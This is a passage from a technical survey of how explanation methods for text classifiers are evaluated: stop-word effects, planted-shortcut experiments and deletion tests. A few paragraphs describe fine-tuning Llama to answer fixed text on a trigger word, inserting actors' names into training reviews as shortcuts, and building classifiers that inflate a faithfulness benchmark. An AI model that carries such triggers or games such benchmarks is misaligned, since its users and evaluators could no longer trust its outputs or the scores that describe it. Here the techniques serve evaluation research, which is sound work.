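The simplest remedy is to leave the classifier alone and hide stop words and punctuation in the display. Doing so breaks the sum. Suppose the restaurant classifier has a constant of −1.5 and the review contains no other tokens with non-zero weights:

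| Part of the score | All tokens shown | Common tokens hidden | Common tokens as a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| great | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| slow | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| the | +3.6 | | |
| full stop | −2.4 | | |
| Common words and punctuation | | | +1.2 |
| Sum | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |

The classifier gives the review a 0.55 probability of being positive. With the common tokens hidden, the visible contributions give a probability of 0.27 and therefore the wrong label. Adding a line for the hidden tokens' total corrects the sum, as it does for a top-ten list. But that total, +1.2, combines +3.6 and −2.4, so a small total can hide large opposing contributions. A display could let people expand the line to see them.

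Centring also leaves the classifier unchanged. For these four tokens, the average contributions add up to +1.45, so the constant rises from −1.5 to −0.05, the score of a review with average counts. The centred contributions add +0.25, which brings the score back to +0.2. For a linear classifier, the centred contributions equal the Shapley values when a missing word takes its average count instead of zero.

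The first drawback of centring is that absent words contribute too. If "terrible" has a raw weight of −2.5 and an average count of 0.1, a review without it gets +0.25. This is reasonable because the absence of "terrible" is weak evidence of a good review, but people may not expect an explanation to include words that aren't in the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000, most of the entries would be for absent words. Again, the display can combine them into one total.

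Centring also works poorly for texts of unusual length. In a review three times as long, with 18 uses of "the" and 24 full stops, their centred contributions would be +7.5 and −5.1, and they would rank highest again. Subtracting the average for reviews of similar length would help. The averages also depend on the collection, so two companies with the same classifier but different customers could get different explanations for the same review.

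For suppressors, Haufe and colleagues (2026) recommend Pattern, a method they introduced in 2013. It replaces each weight with a measure of how the feature varies with the model's output. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connections, uses the covariance of the feature and the output, which is zero if they don't tend to rise or fall together. In the complaints example, the score is 2 for every complaint and 0 for every other message, however often "the" occurs. The covariance is therefore zero for "the" and positive for "problem".

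Pattern describes associations in the data, so its values can differ from what the classifier computes. If "customer" and "service" always occur together and the lasso gives all the weight to "customer", Pattern gives both words the same value, although "service" has no effect on the classifier's score. Pattern's values also don't add up to the score. Pattern is useful for finding which words accompany a prediction, but a table of contributions better shows how the classifier computed it. The more recent PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend Pattern to non-linear models.

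Attention weights need a different correction. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that a large weight on a very short vector has little effect. They proposed measuring

attention weight × length of the transformed vector

In a test on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia, full stops, commas and BERT's special markers had remarkably high attention weights, but their vectors were short, so they contributed little. More frequent words tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 for attention weights. Much of the apparent importance of punctuation in BERT thus came from considering attention weights without the vectors they multiply.

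Like the raw attention weight, the corrected number has no sign and leaves out the vector's effect on the class score. Kobayashi and colleagues also studied a pre-trained BERT not yet trained to classify texts, and looked at each attention step separately. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares the correction with raw attention weights for detecting passages that a language model has made up.

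If the aim is to describe the vocabulary of each class, log-odds with a prior may be a better tool than any classifier's weights. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn proposed the method in *Fightin' Words* (2008) for comparing the language of political parties. It compares the odds of a word in two collections after adding a prior count, usually based on the word's frequency in a larger body of text. It then divides the difference in log-odds by its estimated standard error, which is roughly

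√(1 / (count₁ + prior) + 1 / (count₂ + prior))

Suppose the positive and the negative reviews contain 100,000 tokens each, and the prior counts add up to 10,000:

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Prior count | Difference in log-odds | Divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,500 | 5,300 | 540 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| superb | 30 | 5 | 2 | 1.52 | 3.6 |
| zesty | 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.77 | 1.2 |

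The difference in counts is largest for "the", and the difference in log-odds is largest for "zesty", which occurs only three times. Dividing the difference in log-odds by its standard error puts "superb" first. A common word can still rank high if its use differs consistently, so the method needs no stop-word list. In very large collections, though, even a trivial difference in the use of "the" becomes statistically clear. The method also doesn't use a classifier, so its list can't show why a particular classifier labelled a text as it did.

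### Purity as a measure of explanations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, turn the complaint about common words into a score. They define purity as the percentage of stop words and punctuation among the words an explanation selects, so a lower figure is better. They compared their own method, AIM, with LIME and three others, taking the top ten words from each. AIM, L2X and VIBI train a neural network to select words for many texts at once, whereas LIME starts afresh with each text. They also measured agreement, meaning how often the classifier predicted the same label from the ten words alone as from the full text. These are the results for four of the methods:

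| Method | Purity, film reviews | Agreement, film reviews | Purity, news | Agreement, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 8.2% | 99.6% | 3.8% | 97.9% |
| L2X | 12.9% | 84.8% | 6.6% | 90.1% |
| VIBI | 30.9% | 56.8% | 21.2% | 66.6% |
| LIME | 36.6% | 79.0% | 29.2% | 86.6% |

AIM did best on both purity and agreement, but a method with better purity doesn't always have higher agreement. VIBI had better purity than LIME on both datasets, yet the words it selected reproduced the classifier's prediction far less often. On a third dataset, of hate speech, L2X had much better purity than LIME but lower agreement, at 75.3% against 80.6%.

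Vo and colleagues present purity as a measure of comprehensibility, and it doesn't measure faithfulness. In the restaurant review, the two largest contributions belong to "the" and the full stop, which gives a purity of 100%, the worst possible. The two largest centred contributions belong to "great" and "slow", which gives 0%. Both lists describe the same classifier exactly. Filtering stop words out of any list also gives 0%, without making the list more accurate. If an experiment made articles the true cause of the label, a correct explanation would score badly.

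The score also needs a baseline. Three of the seven distinct words in the hotel review are stop words ("the", "was" and "but"), so words picked at random would score about 43% on average. LIME's 36.6% on film reviews might therefore reflect little more than the share of stop words in the texts.

Purity seems to be related to how easily people can use a list. Vo and colleagues asked 30 students to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative from ten selected words. The students couldn't decide in 8.4% of cases with AIM, 12.2% with L2X and 19.2% with LIME, the same order as the purity scores. When they did decide, they were right 90.1%, 83.0% and 84.1% of the time, with LIME slightly ahead of L2X. Counting undecided cases as failures lowers these figures to about 83%, 73% and 68%, which puts L2X ahead of LIME.

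## Experiments in which the true cause is known

A list without stop words may be easier to use but still name the wrong words. To check, researchers need to know which words actually determined the prediction. Words that people highlight can't tell them this, because agreement with those words shows only plausibility. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of explanation methods, points out that a controlled experiment can supply this ground truth. Researchers can either test an explanation method on a model simple enough to read, or train an opaque model on altered texts in which only certain words predict the label.

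### LIME on readable models

Ribeiro and colleagues took the first approach in 2016. They trained sparse logistic regression models and decision trees to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using 1,600 reviews of each product for training and 400 for testing. The models used at most ten features for any one review, and those features were treated as the correct explanation. They then took ten words from each explanation method and measured recall, the share of the features used by the model that appeared among the ten words.

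LIME, using 15,000 altered versions of each review, averaged more than 90% recall for both kinds of model on both datasets, better than three baselines. One baseline picked ten words at random, which would give about 10% recall on a review of 100 distinct words. Another, called Parzen, fitted a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and picked the words with the largest gradients. Its recall was low, probably because a classifier with so many features is hard to approximate as a whole.

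The greedy baseline removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed or it had removed ten. It matched Parzen on logistic regression but did much worse on decision trees, where deleting one word often changes nothing. For example, if a review contains "food", "about" and "everything", deleting any one of them doesn't change the output of Mardaoui and Garreau's tree. LIME often deletes several words together, so it can detect all three.

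Recall is a lenient measure. If a model used only four words of a review, a ten-word list could contain six irrelevant ones and still score 100%. Recall also ignores the order of the words and which label each one supports. More importantly, the test uses the intrinsic explanation as the correct answer, so LIME could at best equal it. The result shows that LIME usually finds the words used by very simple models, for which post-hoc explanations are least necessary.

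In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of random forests that were equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on the test data. A simulated user, who distrusted any artificial word in an explanation, picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. The artificial words were weak clues to the class, which makes the experiment more realistic. However, it tested whether the explanations led the user to the forest that generalized better, not whether they correctly identified the words each forest used.

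### Reviews in which only articles matter

Adding a clue to the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in an earlier study, which had given pictures of dogs one type of background and pictures of birds another, and treated the background as the correct explanation. A model trained on the same pictures was highly accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal.

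Their solution is to weaken the original evidence. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a new clue that matches the new label. With two classes, a model that ignores the clue can have an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so this limit is 50%. A model that guesses would reach 97% accuracy on 1,000 test reviews less than once in 10²⁴⁰ attempts, so a model that reaches 97% must be using the clue.

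Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Both articles count as correct words for an explanation to identify, because a classifier could learn that "the" means positive and treat every review without it as negative. They trained a recurrent network with attention, much like the one Wiegreffe and Pinter used, and it was more than 97% accurate.

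A faithful list of words would have given the articles nearly all the importance. They received 8.6% of the attention in the first run and an average of 10.3% over 11 runs. Articles make up 7.9% of the words, so their share of the attention was only slightly above chance.

Zhou and colleagues also made two datasets in which only half of each review was informative. In one, the articles in the first half matched the label, and those in the second half were all changed to a single randomly chosen article. The other dataset reversed the halves. These are the average shares of attention over 11 runs, with each group's share of the words in brackets:

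| Where the articles matched the label | Informative articles | Uninformative articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% (7.9%) | none | 89.7% (92.1%) |
| First half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

The first network trained on the "first half" data put almost all its attention on informative articles, which looked like a success. The pattern disappeared when Zhou and colleagues retrained the network, and the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 percentage points. All the networks were over 97% accurate, so their attention weights differed far more than their predictions did.

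The likely reason is that hidden states mix information from different words. In "the beer", the hidden state at "beer" can encode that the previous word was "the", so the network can attend to "beer" and still base its prediction on "the". A bag-of-words logistic regression trained on the same reviews wouldn't have this problem. It should give large weights to "the" and "a" and small, random weights to all other words.

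Rationale models, which pass only selected words to the classifier, did much better. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions, setting the share of words to select at values from 7% to 15%. With one exception, the models found the articles almost as well as possible. The exception, set to 7%, tended to select the first few words of each review, though it still included some articles.

When only half the articles were informative, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but included some uninformative ones. One version in particular selected uninformative articles while leaving out informative ones. Some of this was unavoidable, since a model required to select 9% of the words has to include uninformative ones when only about 4% are informative. But its precision was clearly below the maximum possible under that requirement. Zhou and colleagues consider selecting uninformative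 articles worse than selecting unrelated words, because it suggests that those articles also affected the prediction.

The experiment also shows the risk of using stop-word filters. The articles were the only clue to the label, and standard stop-word lists include both. Filtering them from the display would have removed every correct answer and left a list of sensible beer words unrelated to the label. Filtering them before training would have reduced accuracy to about 50%, which would at least have alerted the developer.

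Pronouns are stop words that can also carry the label. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote male, female and non-binary versions of each, changing only gendered words such as "she" and "her". They trained BERT classifiers to tell the versions apart and applied eight post-hoc methods. Integrated gradients did best of the eight, and LIME was among the top three. A variant of Pattern, which only measured how each word's TF-IDF value varied with the label, put a larger share of its importance on the gendered words than any of the eight.

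This answer key is less certain than the one for the beer reviews. It records which words are associated with the label, but BERT might also respond to words such as "kitchen" because of stereotypes in the texts it was pre-trained on. An explanation that lists "kitchen" would then be faithful but score badly. Wilming and colleagues found that most methods scored much higher on a small network trained only on their sentences, which suggests that some of the apparent errors came from BERT itself. The Pattern variant doesn't use the classifier, so its high score isn't evidence of faithfulness.

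### Planted shortcuts

Random labels produce a model that has learned nothing except the clue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, wanted models that had also learned the real task, because developers usually look for shortcuts in models that otherwise work well. They kept the original texts and labels and added 20% more examples, each containing invented tokens that determined its label. They tested three kinds of shortcut:

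- **Single token:** the token #0 means class 0, and #1 means class 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The last two resemble shortcuts that researchers have found in real classifiers. BERT models trained on IMDB film reviews learned to largely ignore the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone doesn't make a review negative, and the order of the words also matters.

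Bastings and colleagues made two checks before testing any explanations. A model trained on the mixed data had to be almost perfect on new examples containing the shortcut, and all of these models scored at least 99.7%. A model trained only on the original data had to perform at chance on the same examples, and all of these scored 50%. Nothing else in those examples could have predicted the label, so the planted tokens had to be the most important ones.

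They trained a recurrent network and BERT on film review sentences, full IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments that people had marked as toxic or not. Three of the methods they tested use the gradient, which for each token is a vector with hundreds of entries. One common method reduces this vector to a single number by taking its length. Another, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the token's own vector and adds up the products. The third is integrated gradients, which starts from a blank input. The table gives precision for IMDB, which is the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted. It counts only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others.

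| Method | Recurrent: single | Recurrent: context | Recurrent: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

On the recurrent network, all four methods found the single token every time, so that test didn't show which was better. On two-token shortcuts, gradient length was by far the best method for BERT but one of the worst for the recurrent network. Other researchers had dismissed gradient length as too simple because it has no sign and so can't show which label a word supports.

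A method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On the single-token shortcut, taking the length of BERT's gradient gave a precision of 0.99, while averaging the gradient's entries gave about 0.4. On the ordered pair in film review sentences, integrated gradients scored 0.71 with BERT's mask token as the blank input and 0.14 with its padding token. LIME's precision on the IMDB pair rose from 0.44 to 0.70 when Bastings and colleagues increased the number of altered versions from 100 to 1,000, but hardly changed when they used 3,000.

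A precision of about 0.5 on a two-token shortcut often means that a method finds one token and misses the other. The lower the method ranks the missed token, the less likely a person is to see it. On toxic comments, two ways of summarizing the recurrent network's gradient had similar precision for the ordered pair, 0.56 and 0.60, but a reader would have to go through the top 13 words on average to find both tokens with the first, and the top 21 with the second.

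Bastings and colleagues ran each test on a single trained model. Since attention patterns varied so much between Zhou and colleagues' runs, small differences in the table may not be reliable. The large difference for gradient length, 0.96 for BERT and 0.52 for the recurrent network, is probably more reliable, because BERT led by a similar margin on the two-token shortcuts in the other datasets.

### Hand-built models and trigger words

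Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) later extended the design to language models in *XAI-Units*. They fine-tuned a version of Llama with about a billion parameters to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured the share of importance that each explanation method gave to the trigger. For the version of the model that responded most reliably, leave-one-out gave the trigger 100% of the importance, a sampling estimate of Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%.

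Lee and colleagues attribute the low figures for LIME and Kernel SHAP to their linear surrogates, which can't represent a non-linear model. This explanation is doubtful, because a linear surrogate can exactly represent a response that depends on the presence of one word. Kernel SHAP and the sampling method also estimate the same Shapley values, so the gap between 14% and 67% suggests estimation error, perhaps from too few altered prompts. Even an exact method might not give the trigger 100%, because other words may affect how likely the model is to give the fixed response when the trigger is absent. Leave-one-out would not detect this, since it never tests prompts that lack both the trigger and another word.

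For a second version of the model, which responded less reliably, no method gave the trigger more than 8%. The explanations may have been poor, or the model may have relied on other words too. A known-cause test is less informative when the evidence that the model uses the cause is weak.

Building a network by hand removes this doubt, because its designer chooses every weight. Lee and colleagues built such networks for tables of numbers. On a network that computes a weighted sum, six of seven method variants had an error of 0.000, and the seventh, a form of LIME, had an error of 0.005. On networks in which one feature cancels another, no variant was exact. Lee and colleagues computed the correct answers by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually 0, and for such interactions a different baseline could change those answers.

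Hand-built models are useful for finding software faults. One gradient-based method, DeepLIFT, had an average error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had almost none. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a step that a popular software library applied in the wrong place, and correcting the placement reduced the error to zero.

### Weaker and more natural cues

An invented token that always determines the label is an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, 2025) used actors' names instead. They inserted one name into some positive film reviews and another into some negative ones, changing only about 0.3% of the training set, and trained GPT-2 as a classifier. When they replaced the original actor's name in positive test reviews with the name used in negative training reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. The names had a strong effect but did not decide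 every prediction. Even a name that appeared with the expected label only 80% of the time reduced accuracy by 4 points.

Because the effect of the planted names was known, Eshuijs and colleagues could test whether explanations scored them higher than random names. LIME did this better than integrated gradients. So did their own method, which multiplies each attention weight by the effect of the vector it applies to, using only the attention heads that most affect the label. It ranked planted names above random ones about as well as LIME did, with a wider gap between the scores. It ran the model once per review, while LIME ran it 3,000 times. Turning off the heads the method had identified cut the average damage from misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, which confirms that the classifier used those heads.

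However, Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method may fail when a model's prediction depends on the meaning of the whole sentence rather than on a name. Like raw attention weights, the method could then highlight a full stop because the model had stored the evidence there.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, planted tokens in 80% of training examples to see whether explanations can reveal a model's growing reliance on a shortcut during training. The planted token's share of importance peaked around the third of five rounds of training, while accuracy on clean texts stayed high. But the evidence of reliance came from the explanations themselves, and the study did not separately test how the planted tokens changed the predictions. The explanations were also computed with gradient × input, which had been unreliable on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' tests, and one of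 the study's two models was a smaller version of BERT.

Grammar can provide a cue that researchers don't have to plant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset based on subject-verb agreement. In "The keys on the table are", the correct reason for "are" is "keys". This approach is more natural than #0, but it assumes that the model follows the grammar, and the model might have produced "are" for another reason.

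*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures a cue's effect on a model instead of assuming that the model uses it. The researchers specify how facts about an imaginary person affect one another, and a language model writes a text, such as a CV, from those facts. Changing one fact, such as the applicant's race, and regenerating the text produces a matching pair. The difference between a classifier's outputs for the two texts is the effect of the change, which may be close to zero. Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models and found considerable room for improvement. These explanations assign importance to whole concepts such as race or experience, so the test doesn't show whether a method identifies the right words.

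Explanation methods seem to have particular difficulty detecting when the absence of something is evidence for a label. In Zhou and colleagues' image experiments, methods often found a watermark when it was present but missed its absence when that was the reason for the other label. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar gap for features inside a language model, using pairs of texts that differ by one edit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the explanations scored 0.792 at finding the features affected by an insertion and 0.520 at finding those affected by a removal.

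A method that finds planted cues may still fail on natural ones. If #0 determines the label, the correct list of important tokens has one entry. An ordinary review may have 300 small contributions, and a method that always ranks #0 first could still put those in the wrong order. Even among planted cues, the precision of gradient × input on the recurrent network fell from 1.0 for IMDB's single token to 0.35 when the token mattered only in a particular context.

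Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train a similar one that has to rely on a known feature and check that the explanation method finds it. The planted feature should resemble the one they suspect the real model uses. A developer who worries that the model relies on ratings such as "3 out of 10" would learn little from planting a single token.

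## Deletion tests

Planted cues show whether an explanation method can find a known cause, but developers usually want to explain ordinary texts, where the cause is unknown. A deletion test doesn't require a known cause. It removes the tokens an explanation ranks highest, which should change the classifier's output a lot if the explanation is faithful.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most studies use two measures that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Both measures use the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text:

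comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top k tokens)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top k tokens alone)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both range from −1 to 1. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the deleted tokens. Low sufficiency is good because it means those tokens alone are nearly enough to produce the prediction.

The classifier gives the hotel review a 0.80 probability of being negative. The words that most strongly support that label are "rude", "was" and "but", in that order:

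| Words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| rude, was | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| rude, was, but | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Average | | 0.57 | | −0.11 |

Sufficiency is negative because removing "clean" makes the classifier more confident than it was about the full review. Ranking words by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, would put "clean" second. Deleting "rude" and "clean" gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.18, so methods that show which label each word supports score better on this test.

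DeYoung and colleagues average the drop over cut-offs of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Their formula also includes the unaltered text, where the drop is zero, which would reduce the hotel review's average from 0.57 to 0.43. Other researchers leave out the zero or choose different cut-offs, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Sun uses a stricter version that counts only label changes and requires competing methods to delete the same number of distinct tokens.

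In the first results from 2019, LIME's comprehensiveness on film reviews was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random tokens. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME scored 0.437 and attention 0.105. On medical articles, where the classifier was poor, LIME scored only 0.006 and random tokens −0.001. Researchers still use both measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, applies them to LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations of large language models.

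### Why contributions pass the test on a linear classifier

For a linear classifier that uses plain word counts, deleting every copy of a word removes exactly its contribution, so the result of a deletion test follows from subtraction:

new score = old score − sum of the deleted words' contributions

With two classes, the list of contributions gets the best possible comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every cut-off. Suppose a test deletes k words, including one with contribution a but not one with a larger contribution, b. Deleting the second word instead of the first lowers the score by a further b − a. Repeating such swaps leads to the k largest contributions, so deleting any other k words can't lower the score more. For the same reason, keeping any other k words and deleting the rest can't give a higher score. The same holds for the probability, because it rises and falls with the score.

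A perfect result here only confirms the arithmetic, so we learn nothing new about the classifier from it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly points out that testing whether an explanation's numbers add up to the change in output is trivial for methods that guarantee that sum.

The proof depends on what the test deletes. If it removes copies one at a time, each "was" in the hotel review accounts for only −0.3, so "but", at −0.5, should be deleted first. The guarantee fails altogether with normalized TF-IDF, because deleting one word raises the values of the others. Suppose three words have values of 1, 3 and 1 before normalization, raw weights of 1, 0.3 and −1.5, and no constant. The first word has the largest contribution, and deleting it lowers the score from 0.12 to −0.19, but deleting the second lowers it further, to −0.35.

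The test also gives better scores to lists with common words at the top. In the restaurant review, "the" has the largest contribution, and deleting it cuts the probability of a positive label from 0.55 to 0.03. Centred contributions rank "great" first, and deleting that word cuts the probability only to 0.14. The centred list scores worse only because the test compares the text with a version that lacks the word, rather than with an average text.

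### B-cos contributions and LIME on the same classifier

The guarantee for linear classifiers doesn't extend to B-cos classifiers, in which deleting one token changes the contributions of the others. In 2025, Wang and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens at cut-offs from 10% to 90% and averaged the drops. These are the results for comprehensiveness, in percentage points:

| Dataset | B-cos contributions, B-cos classifier | LIME, B-cos classifier | LIME, ordinary BERT |
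|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 64.22 | 57.99 | 44.95 |
| IMDB | 75.33 | 70.05 | 51.45 |
| HateXplain | 59.66 | 40.84 | 22.64 |

On the B-cos classifier, the intrinsic explanation beat LIME by 6.2, 5.3 and 18.8 points. The comparison is fair because the classifier is the same and only the order of deletion differs. Switching from ordinary BERT to the B-cos classifier raised LIME's scores by 13 to 19 points, so a difference in scores between two classifiers can reflect the behaviour of the model as well as the quality of the explanation.

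Wang and colleagues emphasize a comparison of that mixed kind, reporting that B-cos contributions beat the strongest post-hoc method on ordinary BERT by an average of 14.63 points. The B-cos contributions' average lead over the strongest post-hoc method on the B-cos classifier itself is still about 9 points. They also had better sufficiency scores on all three datasets.

A second test, which deletes nothing, gave the same result. Wang and colleagues joined passages from different classes and measured how much of the positive importance for each class was assigned to the matching passage. On AG News, the share was 87.92% for B-cos contributions and 79.30% for LIME on the same classifier. The gap was about 10 points on IMDB and 18 on HateXplain. This test assumes that the classifier's evidence for a class comes from the matching passage, which is likely but not certain.

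In the timing test on IMDB reviews, LIME took 8.92 seconds on the B-cos classifier, over 100 times as long as computing the B-cos contributions. A sampling estimate of Shapley values took 70.49 seconds. Running LIME with more altered versions of each review might improve its ranking but would make it slower.

Comprehensiveness peaked when the exponent B was about 1.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall at higher values to the many contributions close to zero, whose order means little. A test with cut-offs up to 90% depends on that order, so it can penalize an explanation for concentrating on a few words, even though a short list is easier to read.

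### Deletion curves for discharge summaries

For 20 discharge summaries, Miok and colleagues deleted LIME's top ten tokens in order, one at a time, and recorded the neural classifier's probability for its original prediction after each deletion. The probability typically fell sharply after one or two deletions and levelled off after three or four. Deleting random tokens caused a gentler decline, so LIME had found a few tokens that mattered much more than most.

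Miok and colleagues conclude that the rest of the list has little explanatory value and may mislead anyone who reads all of it. But a curve can also level off because the probability is approaching zero. Suppose a text has a score of +3, and three of its words contribute +3 each. Deleting those words one after another takes the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, then 0.05, then 0.002. The third deletion barely changes the probability, although it lowers the score as much as the first. Plotting the score instead of the probability would distinguish the two explanations.

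In another demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about an imaginary patient with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 versions with words missing. The classifier gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 of a long hospital stay. Some contained only ten tokens. One version with a probability of 0.778 was mostly ungrammatical and no longer mentioned the patient's shortness of breath or the plan to admit her for observation.

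Miok and colleagues see this as a fundamental flaw in methods that delete words, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They don't report the probability for the intact note, so it is unclear how much the deletions changed it. The version that scored 0.778 still contained "diabetes", "chronic disease", "pain" and "nitroglycerin", which could reasonably suggest a long stay. The classifier was also trained only on patients with kidney stones, so even the complete note was unusual compared with its training data.

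### Unnatural texts

In a deletion test, a classifier trained on complete reviews may respond unpredictably to a fragment such as "The room, but the rude." Its probability might fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words were important. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) is about this problem. The problem matters less for a linear bag-of-words classifier, which applies the same formula to every set of word counts, so the effect of a deletion is exactly what the contributions predict.

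For neural classifiers, comparing the result with random deletion helps control for the effect of broken text, because random deletion breaks texts too. It can't control for this effect completely, since deleting "not" may disrupt a sentence differently from deleting "the".

Another remedy is to train the classifier on texts with randomly masked words, so that it has seen gaps before. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling-8B, define faithfulness to require that an explanation predict the effects of specified changes to the text and that training has prepared the model for those changes. By this definition, deletion is not a valid test of a classifier trained only on complete texts. But training on masked texts changes the classifier, so it can't make deletion a valid test of one already in use.

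Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that comprehensiveness can depend heavily on how a classifier responds to texts with words deleted. They built classifiers that gave the same predictions and explanations as the originals for complete reviews but responded differently to incomplete ones. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original classifier. The result doesn't show that ordinary classifiers behave this way, but a high comprehensiveness score alone is weak evidence of faithfulness when a developer has an incentive to raise it.

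Researchers can also remove the top-ranked tokens from the training and test texts, train a new classifier and measure how far its accuracy falls. Training on incomplete texts prepares the new classifier for the incomplete test texts, but Hsia and colleagues object that it is not the model the explanation was about. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that retraining did not change its overall ranking of explanation methods, but it gives no figures for that test.

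### Redundant words

Retraining is especially misleading when several words carry the same information. A classifier retrained without "customer" can rely on "service" instead, even if the original classifier gave all its weight to "customer".

Redundancy also affects tests without retraining. Zhou and Shah (2022) give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. Removing any one of the three adjectives may leave the prediction unchanged, although together they determine it.

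Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "great" or "superb", and 0.5 otherwise. For a review with both words, deleting only "great" gives a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as deleting an irrelevant word. Deleting both gives 0.4. Averaging over several cut-offs therefore helps reveal the words' effect if the explanation ranks both near the top.

Sufficiency also helps, because keeping only "great" leaves the probability at 0.9, whereas keeping only an irrelevant word lowers it to 0.5. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) therefore recommends reading the two measures together. If the chosen words are enough for the prediction but removing them changes little, the model could have reached the same label from other words.

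No explanation can pass some deletion tests when words are redundant. If a model outputs 1 when either of two words is present and 0 otherwise, deleting one word has no effect and deleting both lowers the output by 1. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that one existing test requires each word's score to equal the effect of deleting it alone, 0, and the two scores to add up to the effect of deleting both, 1.

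### Soft deletion

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how an explanation ranks tokens, not on the size of their importance scores. Suppose one explanation gives "rude" 0.9 and "was" 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the words in the same order, so the results are identical at every cut-off. If the test deletes both words at once, even their order makes no difference.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed a softer version, which sets some of the entries in each token's vector to zero. For a token with importance a, between 0 and 1, soft comprehensiveness removes each entry with probability a, while soft sufficiency keeps each entry with probability a. A token with importance 0.9 thus loses about 90% of its vector in the first test and 10% in the second. To make results easier to compare,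 they divide the drop in probability by the drop for a blank input:

soft comprehensiveness = [p(full text) − p(altered text)] / [p(full text) − p(blank input)]

They count negative drops as zero.

Zhao and Aletras checked how often each measure scored a real explanation better than a random one. Comprehensiveness did so in 39.4% of cases and its soft version in 52.9%. For sufficiency, the figures were 34.9% and 46.2%. Soft deletion did better, but even 52.9% is close to chance. Ties may explain some of the figures below 50%, since a tie doesn't count as a success. Some of the real explanations may also have been little better than random, because they came from attention and gradient methods. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) found a similar problem with measures for explanations that language models write, none of which beat chance on every model and task.

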